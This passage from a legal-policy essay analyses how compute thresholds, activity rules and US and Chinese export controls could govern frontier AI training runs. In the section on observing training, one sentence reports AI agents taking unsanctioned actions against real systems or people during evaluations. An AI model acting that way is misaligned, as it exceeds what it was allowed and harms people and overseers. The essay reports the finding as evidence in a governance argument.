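The seabed chamber had to define "activities in the Area" before it could say what sponsors were responsible for. It included lifting minerals to the surface and removing the water and worthless material at sea, but not extracting the metal in a plant on land. It included the work at sea partly because a narrower reading would have exempted some of the operations most dangerous to the environment. A rule on training similarly needs to specify which steps in making a model it covers.

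Most governments have not made rules on the activity of training. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no frontier developer. In these jurisdictions, 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI.

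A definition also needs a threshold, or it would cover small training runs such as a student's homework. Legislators have mostly based the threshold on the number of operations used in training. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, gives several reasons for using this measure: developers cannot train without computation, they can estimate the amount beforehand, and only expensive projects use a lot of it. The article treats the threshold as a filter for choosing models to examine more closely, because the number of operations is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

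| Law | Threshold | What it requires above the threshold | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission; assess and reduce risks; report serious incidents | Threshold unchanged; Commission can impose fines since 2 August |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Publish safety information; report critical incidents; extra duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | In force since 1 January |
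| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Similar to California, with faster incident reports | Amended early in the year to follow California more closely; applies from 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 FLOP, with further criteria in a decree | Assess and reduce risks; set up a system for handling incidents | In force since 22 January, with a grace period for fines |

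The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems but left those for general-purpose models on schedule. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the 10^25 threshold as still in force in September.

At the example run's speed per chip, a developer needs about 2,900 H100s to reach 10^25 FLOP in 100 days and about 29,000 to reach 10^26. The example run passes the EU threshold of 10^25 after two days and the 10^26 thresholds after twenty.

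In the EU, crossing the threshold creates a presumption that the model poses systemic risk. The provider can contest it, but Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the provider bears the burden of proof. Under the Commission's guidelines, the duty to notify can arise before training is complete. For example, a developer that plans a run of 5×10^26 FLOP knows from the start that it will cross the threshold.

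None of the four laws bans training or requires a licence for it. They use the amount of training to decide which developers have duties, but their authority over those developers has a different basis. The EU's authority depends on the market. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the act covers providers that place models on the EU market, wherever they are based. An international ban or licence could take tested definitions from these laws, but little else.

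### What the FLOP count includes

Developers can estimate the count by reversing the chip calculation for the example run, multiplying the number of chips by the speed they achieve and the time they run. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a developer could honestly report 8×10^25 FLOP for a run that used slightly more than 10^26. An error of that size matters little for the example run but a lot for one near the threshold. *Training compute thresholds*, a study for the EU, calls for standard methods and discusses the difficulty of estimating the count for complex model designs.

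There is more contention over which operations to include, because training now has several stages. In pre-training, the model learns from a very large amount of data. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the training software adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. Published estimates of training compute usually covered only the final pre-training run, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. The EU and California also count reinforcement learning. The Commission's guidelines include any computation that directly contributes to updating the model's weights, but exclude the training of separate models that only score its answers.

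If the developer in the example did all the pre-training in C and all the reinforcement learning in D, the EU and California would count the full 5×10^26 FLOP. Under a treaty that covered only pre-training, the total would be 3.4×10^26 FLOP, and the 46,000 chips in D would be outside the rule.

Fine-tuning a model means training it further, usually on a narrower set of data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider itself only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Even then, its duties cover only the modification.

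A third of the compute used in the example run is about 1.7×10^26 FLOP. A company could fine-tune that model on all 46,000 chips in D for 100 days, using 1.6×10^26 FLOP, and stay below this limit, although a new model trained with a sixteenth as much compute would reach the systemic-risk threshold. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes a fallback for companies that cannot know or estimate the original model's training compute. If the original model poses systemic risk, the limit becomes a third of 10^25, or 3.3×10^24 FLOP. Strangely, this is a fiftieth of the limit for a company that knows the compute used in the example run.

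California's SB 53 adds the compute of the original training run to that of any fine-tuning the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". Read literally, this means a start-up that lightly modifies a frontier model has produced a frontier model of its own. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, set a separate fine-tuning threshold of 3×10^25 operations, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

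Distillation trains a new model, often a smaller one, on the outputs of a more capable one. The EU count leaves out the compute that trained the more capable model, even if the same company made both. A distilled model can therefore have much of the ability of a model trained with 5×10^26 FLOP while its own count is below the threshold. New York's legislature tried to address this in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The amended act follows California's approach much more closely, so the clause is mainly useful as a precedent for drafters.

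Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates for use in training. The EU counts the computation used to generate it, including for samples the developer discards, unless the data is publicly accessible. If a model writes 100 answers and the developer trains on the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts. SB 53 does not mention synthetic data. Its list covers the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", and a developer could reasonably argue that generating data is none of these.

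Even a complete count becomes a worse measure of capability over time, because better methods produce better models from the same amount of computation. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research that found improvements in algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. The United States set its first 10^26 threshold in October 2023, in an executive order that President Trump has since revoked. If algorithms kept improving at the same rate, by October 2026 a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model from 2023 with about 6×10^24 FLOP, which is below every threshold in the table. The nine-month estimate is an average from past models, so it may be well off for any particular one.

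Models can also become more capable after training by using more computation on each answer. Ansari found that none of the existing thresholds account for this. As an illustration, Ansari suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in one design might require only 10^24 in a design that uses more computation per answer.

The largest training runs keep growing, so a fixed compute threshold catches more ordinary models every year. Raising the threshold would exempt those models but miss more of the capable models trained with less compute. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked*, the European Commission may revise the threshold or add other indicators by delegated act, without new legislation. If a treaty fixed the number in its main text, every party would usually have to ratify a change.

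### When several sites make one run

Meta's Prometheus spreads training over several sites, as Google did in 2023 when it trained Gemini Ultra on chips in multiple data centres. Both companies have fast private links between their buildings. The known runs over the ordinary internet are much smaller.

In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights), on machines on three continents. The company found that the chips spent about 83% of the time computing, compared with 96% when all the machines were in the United States. At 83%, a run that needs 100 days of computing would take about 120 days. In 2026 a group of volunteers and companies trained Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters, over the internet.

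A common approximation is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. Each of these two models was trained on about a trillion tokens, which gives roughly 6×10^22 FLOP for INTELLECT-1 and 5×10^23 for Covenant-72B. The latter is a thousandth of the example run, and these results are weak evidence of how much efficiency a run a thousand times larger would lose over such links. The evidence is better for a company with its own fibre.

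Whether two sites make one run depends on what the rule counts. A definition based on the physical cluster can miss a run split between sites. The 2023 American order also required reports on large clusters, which it defined as machines in a single data centre that could together perform at least 10^20 operations per second. In the number format usual for training, C's 100,000 H100s have a peak of 9.9×10^19, just below that threshold, and D's 46,000 have a peak less than half as high. Together they exceed the threshold, but the order did not add up separate sites.

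The EU counts compute by model, which works better. According to Freshfields, the Commission treats a model as the same one from its first large pre-training run onwards, throughout development and use. All the compute that contributes to it counts, wherever it happens. The Commission's guidelines also cover a common technique for distant sites, in which each site trains its own copy for a while and the developer then averages the results. They include the compute behind every set of weights that a developer merges, so C's 3.4×10^26 FLOP and D's 1.6×10^26 count as one run of 5×10^26.

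Counting by model makes it harder to decide who is responsible, because the total belongs to the developer and each host has authority over only its own part. A treaty would have to state whether C and D must both license the whole run or whether a licence from A is enough for both. If both hosts must license it, either can stop its own part. If A's licence is enough, the hosts depend on A's judgement, much as other states depend on the sponsoring state in the seabed system.

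### How a state would know that training is happening

The main objection to activity rules is that nobody can observe training directly. Chip counts and power readings don't show what the chips in C are doing, and even the operator's logs show only which customer used them and for how long. Only the developer knows for certain which jobs contributed to which model. On this view, a treaty should attach its duties to the place or the hardware instead.

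EU practice gives the objection some support, since the provider itself estimates the figure that decides whether a model crosses the threshold. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can evaluate models and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. But a model's abilities are at best indirect evidence of how many operations were used to train it.

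Supporters of activity rules can reply that the risk comes from training, not from the chips themselves. The same hardware runs weather forecasts, drug research and chatbots, and a limit on large data centres would restrict all of these. The example run needs only about 1% of the world's AI computing power, so a limit on chips strict enough to prevent it would affect a great deal of harmless work. Fisheries law also shows that a state can regulate an activity it sees only indirectly. Patrols infer from boats, nets and the fish in the hold whether somebody has broken the fishing rules. An activity rule can use evidence from places and machines in the same way.

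The reply is persuasive about what the duty should cover, but it overstates how closely risk follows training. Unlike an oil discharge, a training run usually harms nobody while it happens. Some of the danger arises in stages that the FLOP count leaves out, such as evaluation, which the Commission's guidelines exclude from training compute. Schwab and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded nineteen cases of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people across ten evaluation runs.

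Suppose a treaty required a licence for any run above 10^26 FLOP. If the developer in the example applied for one, its application would include the total, and C and D could each compare their own records with it. If it did not apply, C's site alone would pass 10^26 FLOP after about 29 days and D's after about 64, so a host that read the operator's logs could notice the unlicensed run before it finished. If the threshold were 4×10^26 FLOP, neither site would reach it alone. The treaty would therefore need a second, much lower threshold, perhaps 10^25 FLOP for one customer at one site, above which a host must report the job to the other parties. C's site would cross that threshold on the third day and D's on the seventh.

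## Rules attached to chips: how export controls follow goods abroad

Rules on territory or activity depend on the host state to inspect the site or read the operator's logs. A rule attached to the chips gives power to a state that hosts neither the data centre nor the developer. In the example run, that is state B, where the company that designed the 146,000 chips has its headquarters.

Any state may stop goods from leaving its own territory. American export controls go further, because they continue to apply to certain goods abroad. A company in C that wants to resell a controlled chip may need a licence from Washington, even if neither the company nor the chip has ever been in the United States. Most companies comply, although the legal basis is open to dispute.

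### The American test

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which apply to every item that is "subject to" them. An item can be subject to them in four ways.

| Route | What it covers | A chip designed in the US and made in Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Anything in the United States, including goods in transit | Only if it passes through the US |
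| US origin | Anything of American origin, wherever it is now | The design files, but not the finished chip |
| Minimum US content | Foreign goods in which controlled American parts exceed a share of the value, usually 25% | Seldom decisive |
| Foreign direct product rule | Foreign goods made directly with listed American technology, software or equipment, for listed destinations or users | Yes |

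Sending an item from one foreign country to another is a re-export. A change of user or use inside one foreign country is an in-country transfer. The regulations treat both much like an export from the United States. An item subject to the regulations needs a licence only in some cases, depending on what it is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. For example, an American pencil in France is subject to the regulations, but reselling it to Italy doesn't require a licence.

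The content test counts only the American parts that would need a licence for the destination. Suppose a server assembled abroad sells for $300,000 and contains $60,000 of such parts. The share is 20%, so the regulations don't cover the server for most destinations, but they do if it is going to Iran, for which the limit is 10%. BIS has set the limit at zero for some goods.

The foreign direct product rule dates from 1959 and can apply to goods that contain no American parts. An item must meet two conditions. The first is that it was made directly from listed American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment came from such technology. The second concerns where the item is going or who will receive it. The rule now has several versions, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced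 Computing* (2024) explains that each covers specific combinations of items, destinations, users and uses. The same foreign chip can therefore be subject to American law for one customer and not for another.

### One chip from design to data centre

An American company designs a chip in California and sends the design files to Taiwan, which is an export because the files are American technology. A Taiwanese foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs, produces the chip on American, Dutch and Japanese machines and joins it to memory from South Korea. The result is a Taiwanese product, but it is still subject to the American regulations because the design and some of the machines bring it under the foreign direct product rule.

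Whether a chip is on the control list depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H100's TPP is 990 × 16, or 15,840. The strictest controls start at 4,800, or lower for chips with high performance relative to their area.

A foundry may not know how powerful the chips it makes will be. A designer can lie about a chip's performance, or have another firm package several modest chips into a powerful one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore requires foundries to presume that an advanced logic chip is controlled. A foundry can overcome this presumption if the Bureau has approved the designer, or if the chip meets other conditions, such as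 being packaged by an approved company.

Another firm then builds the chip into a server, perhaps in Mexico, and ships the server to C. Each of these moves is a re-export. If C is Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, the shipment has needed a licence since 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives the risk of diversion as the reason, and exempts buyers with an American parent company if certain reports are filed. A buyer with a Chinese parent faces a separate licence requirement wherever it operates. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traces this separate requirement to November 2023.

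The operator in the example run has its headquarters in B. If B is the United States and C is Malaysia, the operator could install all 100,000 chips without a licence and without being asked how large a model it meant to train on them. The current rules depend on the buyer's nationality and not on the size of the training run.

### The Soviet pipeline dispute

The idea that American law follows American technology had its hardest test in 1982. After Poland's government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan blamed Moscow and banned exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, which was building a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. European firms were supplying the turbines and compressors, many of which contained American parts or relied on American licences. In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to foreign companies that were under American ownership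 or control, or that made such equipment with American technology, even where they had already signed contracts.

The European Community sent Washington a legal protest in August. It argued that "goods and technology do not have any nationality" and that no known rule of international law let a state use goods abroad as a basis for authority over the people who held them. Some European firms had promised in their licence agreements to respect American export law. The Community argued that a private contract could not give the United States jurisdiction it otherwise lacked, and it objected to regulations that encouraged firms to make such promises.

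European governments also told their companies to deliver. France requisitioned the services of Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texan company, and three of its compressors left Le Havre for the Soviet Union on 26 August. The Commerce Department cut the subsidiary off from American goods and technology the same day. Britain used a 1980 statute to forbid several firms from complying with the American ban.

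One case reached a court outside the United States. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company owned by Geosource of Houston through another Dutch company, had agreed to sell a French buyer 2,400 strings of geophones, instruments that detect ground vibrations, for use in the Soviet Union. In July 1982 it told the buyer that the American ban prevented delivery. The buyer sued, and on 17 September the president of the District Court in The Hague ordered Sensor to deliver.

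The judge rejected three possible grounds for the American rule. He rejected nationality because a 1956 treaty between the United States and the Netherlands treated a company formed under Dutch law as Dutch. He rejected the protective principle because the ban served foreign policy, and he did not think an interest of this kind justified overriding another state's authority. He rejected the effects ground because shipping geophones from the Netherlands to the Soviet Union had no direct and unlawful effect on American territory.

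*Sensor* was about ownership, though writers often cite it as authority against rules that follow goods abroad. The United States claimed jurisdiction over the company because its parent was Texan, so the judge didn't need to decide whether American law could follow a product made with American technology. The ruling was also an interim order by a single judge. The Community's protest is much more relevant, though it came from an interested party and isn't a judgment.

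Reagan lifted the ban on 13 November 1982, having gained little from it except a general understanding with the allies on trade with the East. In 1985 Congress limited the president's power to break existing contracts for foreign policy reasons. The regulations still covered re-exports and goods made abroad with American technology, but for most of the next 35 years Washington applied them sparingly to the foreign-made goods.

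### From Huawei to AI chips

In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, on its Entity List, which bars listed companies from receiving items subject to US export regulations without a licence. Huawei continued to buy chips from Taiwan, because most chips made there were not subject to the regulations. In May 2020 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote a foreign direct product rule specifically for Huawei, covering chips that Huawei had designed and a foreign plant had made with American equipment. Foundries could still sell Huawei chips designed by other firms, so in August BIS extended the rule to almost any chip made with American technology or tools if Huawei was a party to the sale.

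The Taiwanese foundry TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders in May and stopped shipping in September. France had ordered its companies to deliver equipment for the pipeline in 1982, but no government gave such an order for Huawei. The reasons were mostly political and commercial rather than legal. European governments wanted the pipeline, which was a European project, but several of them already distrusted Huawei, a Chinese customer. TSMC also could not run its plants without American machines, so losing American supplies would have cost it far more than losing Huawei.

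BIS used the same method for AI chips on 7 October 2022, with one foreign direct product rule for advanced chips bound for China and another for goods bound for supercomputers there. These controls did not at first cover chips that exchanged data with each other below a set rate, and Nvidia soon sold China the A800 and H800, which were under the limit. BIS found that such chips could train AI models almost as well, and in October 2023 it dropped the data-rate test and extended the licence requirement to several dozen more countries. In December 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip, and two more foreign direct product rules for chip-making equipment.

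The December 2024 equipment rules exempted countries that had adopted comparable controls, including Japan and the Netherlands, but not South Korea or Taiwan. An earlier Dutch case shows how such an arrangement helps an ally. In 2023 the United States claimed authority over some older lithography machines made by the Dutch company ASML because they contained American parts. In September 2024 the Netherlands extended its own licensing to those machines, and ASML began applying to The Hague instead of Washington. A Dutch licence for a machine leaving the Netherlands rests on territory, the least disputed basis for jurisdiction. By adopting their own controls, allies mostly avoided the legal question of whether the United States could regulate their exports.

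American export controls reach furthest when they apply to Chinese chips. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that using certain Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend line, risked breaking those controls. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* lists imprisonment among the possible penalties. BIS reasons that the designer or the foundry probably used American software or machines without the necessary licence. The United States would therefore claim authority over any Ascend chips in the data centre in C, although its only connection with them might be a machine in the factory. American-designed chips can meanwhile become easier to sell, as when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some exports to China from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review.

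### The AI Diffusion Rule

The most ambitious chip rule was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, issued in the last week of the Biden administration. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with some exceptions. The chips a buyer could get depended on its country.

| Group | Members | Chips allowed |
|---|---|---|
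| Close partners | The US and 18 others, including Japan, the UK, Germany and Taiwan | No cap |
| Most of the world | Among others India, Israel, Switzerland, the UAE and 17 of the 27 EU members | 790 million TPP per country for 2025–27, about 50,000 H100-equivalents |
| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | China, Russia, Iran and others | Presumption of refusal |

In the middle group, orders of up to about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year did not count towards the cap, and large operators could apply for an authorisation exempting them from it. A company from the first group could obtain a universal authorisation, which let it build in the middle group if it kept no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the first group and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. A company from the middle group could seek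 a national authorisation, which allowed it up to 320,000 H100-equivalents in a country by the end of 2027. Holders of either authorisation had security and reporting duties.

If C and D had both been in the middle group, D's 46,000 chips would have fitted under its national cap, leaving almost nothing for anyone else in the country. C's 100,000 would have been twice its cap, so the operator from B would have needed a universal authorisation. Under the 7% limit, it could then have put 100,000 H100s in C only if it owned the equivalent of at least 1.4 million worldwide, and few companies own that many. A territorial rule in C might have had the same effect, but Washington set these limits and C had no vote on them.

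The rule also required a licence for the weights of closed models, meaning models whose weights the developer had not published, if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. A foreign direct product rule extended this requirement to weights produced abroad on chips that were themselves subject to the regulations. A chip made in Taiwan with American software and machines would therefore bring weights produced on it in C under American law. The example run would have been well over the threshold, and so would the part of it done in D. A developer from outside the first group could have needed B's permission to send its own model home.

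The US AI Diffusion Rule came closer than any other American rule to what a treaty on training would have to do, because it used controls on chips to limit the amount of computation in each country and to control the models trained on them. Allies disliked it. On the day of its release, two European commissioners said they were concerned because it split the EU's single market by putting member states in two different groups.

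GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), from the audit office of the US Congress, records that the Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Companies would have had to start complying with most of it two days later. The department formally rescinded it eighteen months later through the November 2026 rule, which states that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", so there is no evidence on whether its caps would have worked.

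The rescission removed the country caps, the data centre authorisations, the control on weights and the foreign direct product rule attached to that control. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips still covers every destination in the world. The United States thus asserts authority over nearly every advanced AI chip outside China, though it currently requires licences for only some of them. The same November rule also restricts renting out these chips' computing power.

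### The order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to AI models directly. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic, an American developer, in a letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, and according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the net effect was that it had to switch both models off for all its customers.

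The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, and argued that the weaknesses shown were minor and that other public models could find them too.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that a particular transaction now needs a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has sent such letters fairly often to chip and equipment suppliers, usually about named customers in China, and the breadth of this one was unprecedented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds it cited:

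- section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security
- section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia

The second ground fits badly because the order applied to every foreign national, Canadians as much as Russians. The more basic difficulty with the first is that it requires an export. The models' weights stayed on Anthropic's servers, and a user abroad sends a question and receives an answer without ever seeing the weights or the source code. In three published opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had told companies that remote use of software is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill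 to give BIS power over remote access to controlled items, which suggests that some legislators thought BIS had no such power.

Commerce could answer that giving access to a model releases its technology, because a rival can train its own model on the answers to a great many questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this a considerable stretch. It draws a comparison with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations don't treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The essay also discusses law professor Alan Rozenshtein's theory that individual answers could be controlled technology if they contain information needed to make a controlled item. But the letter restricted the models as a whole and named no such items.

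A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. Three days later, Lutnick exempted listed organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees for Mythos 5 but kept the restriction on Fable 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the controls on 30 June, after they had kept the models offline for 18 days, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The withdrawal left a court with little reason to rule on them. The head of BIS later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

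The doubts about the order concern American statute. International law was no real obstacle, because Anthropic is an American company with its staff and servers largely in the United States, which supported jurisdiction by both nationality and territory. The order is therefore weak evidence of how far a chip rule can reach. If a foreign developer had trained the models on American chips abroad, Commerce would have had no one to send such a letter to, and would have needed something like the weights control. That control was still formally in the regulations in June, but Commerce had promised not to enforce it and did not rely on it in the letter.

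### China's version

China controls most of the world's refining of rare earths, a group of metals that go into magnets, lasers and some materials used in chip-making. It put seven of them under export licences in April 2025. On 9 October 2025 it went much further and adopted the American method. From December, a foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to ship certain magnets and other materials between two foreign countries in either of these cases:

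- Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the item's value
- the manufacturer had used Chinese technology for mining, refining or magnet-making

China's first test works like the American content rule but with a far lower limit, and its second works like the American foreign direct product rule. Chinese officials would have considered applications case by case if the materials were for making logic chips of 14 nanometres or below, or for AI research with potential military uses. The list covered materials that AI chip makers use, but not the chips. China had taken a smaller step in December 2024, when it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States and threatened to punish people in any country who passed Chinese supplies on to it.

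American officials reacted much as the Europeans had in 1982. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, called the October rules a "global supply-chain power grab", and President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. Trump and Xi Jinping reached a truce at the end of October, and China suspended the rules for a year before their main provisions took effect. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that China also extended its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports, to 27 January. The general licence requirements for these minerals and the ban on exports to the American military remain in force.

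China has thus kept its version available but unused. Like the AI Diffusion Rule, it has never been tested in practice, so other governments don't yet know how strictly Beijing would have checked a magnet with 0.1% Chinese content shipped from Germany to Mexico.

### Whether authority over goods is lawful

Critics of these controls argue that the designer's nationality does not pass to later owners with the goods. The connection is even weaker under the foreign direct product rule, which can cover a chip whose only link with the United States is a machine that helped make it. Ryngaert's doubt about dollar payments that merely clear through an American bank applies at least as strongly here.

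China's rules also raise a practical problem. If one indispensable input is enough to give a country jurisdiction over a chip, the United States can claim it for the design software, the Netherlands for the lithography, Japan for the chemicals and China for the materials. A buyer in C could then need four licences to install one server.

One defense that governments and companies have offered for export controls that follow goods abroad is that buyers know the conditions and accept them with the goods. This argument works for a first buyer who signs a contract, but less well for someone who acquires the chip later or whose government objects. Consent is much more convincing when a state gives it. Governments that import weapons routinely promise not to pass them on without permission, and in 2022 Germany respected Switzerland's refusal to let it send Swiss-made ammunition to Ukraine. Germany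 was keeping its own promise, so it didn't matter whether Swiss law applied there.

Another defence is that no state has to trade with anyone. The United States can refuse to supply a foreign company for almost any reason, including that the company resold a chip. It carries out the refusal at home, so it respects the rule in the *Lotus* judgment against enforcing its law on another state's territory without permission. This argument strongly supports denying future supplies, but it does much less to justify criminal penalties for a foreigner who made a sale between two foreign countries that both allowed it. Those penalties, which can reach twenty years in prison under American law, presuppose that American law applied to the sale.

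The security argument relies on the protective principle. The argument is stronger for AI chips that might help to design weapons than it was for geophones, and UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) requires every state to control exports and re-exports of materials related to weapons of mass destruction. But a cap on chip exports to Portugal or Switzerland is hard to describe as self-defence.

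State practice gives the American chip rules some legal support. Few allies have protested against them on legal grounds since 2020, which helps Washington under the *Lotus* principle that states may act unless international law prohibits it. China's adoption of similar rules could count as further support. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because allied companies complied under threat of losing their suppliers, and the United States and China, the main users of such rules, have each denounced the other's. No international court has ruled on them. Control over re-exports of American-made goods is now hard to challenge. The claim over foreign goods whose only American link is the tools used to make them remains legally doubtful, though it is effective in practice as long as those tools have no substitute.

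### B's power over the example run

Before delivery, B can prevent the run by refusing licences for the 146,000 chips, or it can grant them on condition that the operator reports any customer that uses more than 10^25 FLOP in a hundred days. The operator has a strong incentive to comply while it waits for the next generation of chips.

Afterwards B has much less control. Suppose that on day 50 it learns that the developer has no licence for the run. Its officials cannot enter the building in C or D. It can blacklist the chips' owner, which stops spare parts, technical support and future shipments, but the installed chips will keep working, and the run needs only another 50 days. To stop the run, B has to persuade C to cut the power or use its authority over the operator, which is a B company. It would have no such authority over an operator from C.

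The main difficulty is timing, because B has to decide whether to allow a chip's export years before anyone knows what it will compute. The AI Diffusion Rule's cap would have kept 100,000 chips out of C regardless of their purpose, unless the operator had an authorisation.

A treaty could remove the legal doubt. If C and D agreed to accept chips on the treaty's conditions, their own laws would impose those conditions on companies there, and B would not need to claim authority over goods abroad. Few supplier states would have to join, because chip designs, lithography machines and fast memory each come mostly from one or two countries. The most advanced foundries, however, are in Taiwan, which most states do not recognise and which could not easily sign. The drafters would have to include Taiwan through a separate arrangement or rely on the foreign direct product rule for the chips made there.

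## Renting chips from abroad: the US remote access rule of November 2026

Export controls apply when somebody ships a chip, resells it or puts it to a new use. A company that rents computing power never receives a chip, because it sends its data and programs to a data centre over a network and gets the results back the same way. For several years, Chinese developers that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore use them remotely in Malaysia or Indonesia, and BIS guidance suggested that this was lawful.

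### How renting escaped the controls

In January 2009 BIS advised that providing computing capacity over a network falls outside the export regulations, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the reason, which is that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The advice concerned cloud computing in general and long predated the training of frontier models on rented chips.

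In October 2023 BIS began to require a licence for sending advanced chips anywhere in the world "for an entity" headquartered in China. It did not specify whether a Malaysian data centre that bought chips to rent to a Chinese customer was buying them "for" that customer. Renting appeared to remain legal, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this to the sudden rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the leading importers of American AI chips.

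In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Aivres, a server maker based in California, had sold 32 racks of Nvidia's GB200 servers to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. Each rack holds 72 chips, so the order came to about 2,300. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was to use the chips over a network. It could not have bought any of them without an American licence. At 2,592,000 TPP per rack, the 32 racks equal about 5,200 H100s. With the 40% utilisation assumed for the example run, they could do 1.8×10^25 FLOP in 100 days, more than the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

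BIS took two smaller steps before the November rule. In January 2026 it made some chip sales to China conditional on the buyer screening its own remote users (Federal Register, 2026). About a year after the Commerce Department stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it would enforce the licence requirement for Chinese companies' operations outside China. That guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

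### What the rule requires

BIS released the rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, which binds companies while the agency collects comments. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. WilmerHale takes this unusual statement as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

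The new section 744.24 of the regulations requires a licence from anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, knowing that a data centre will use them to give "restricted companies" access to more than 12 million TPP. A restricted company is one whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and Venezuela. BIS will review applications case by case but presumes refusal for most direct sales to the same companies, so it is more lenient towards renting than buying.

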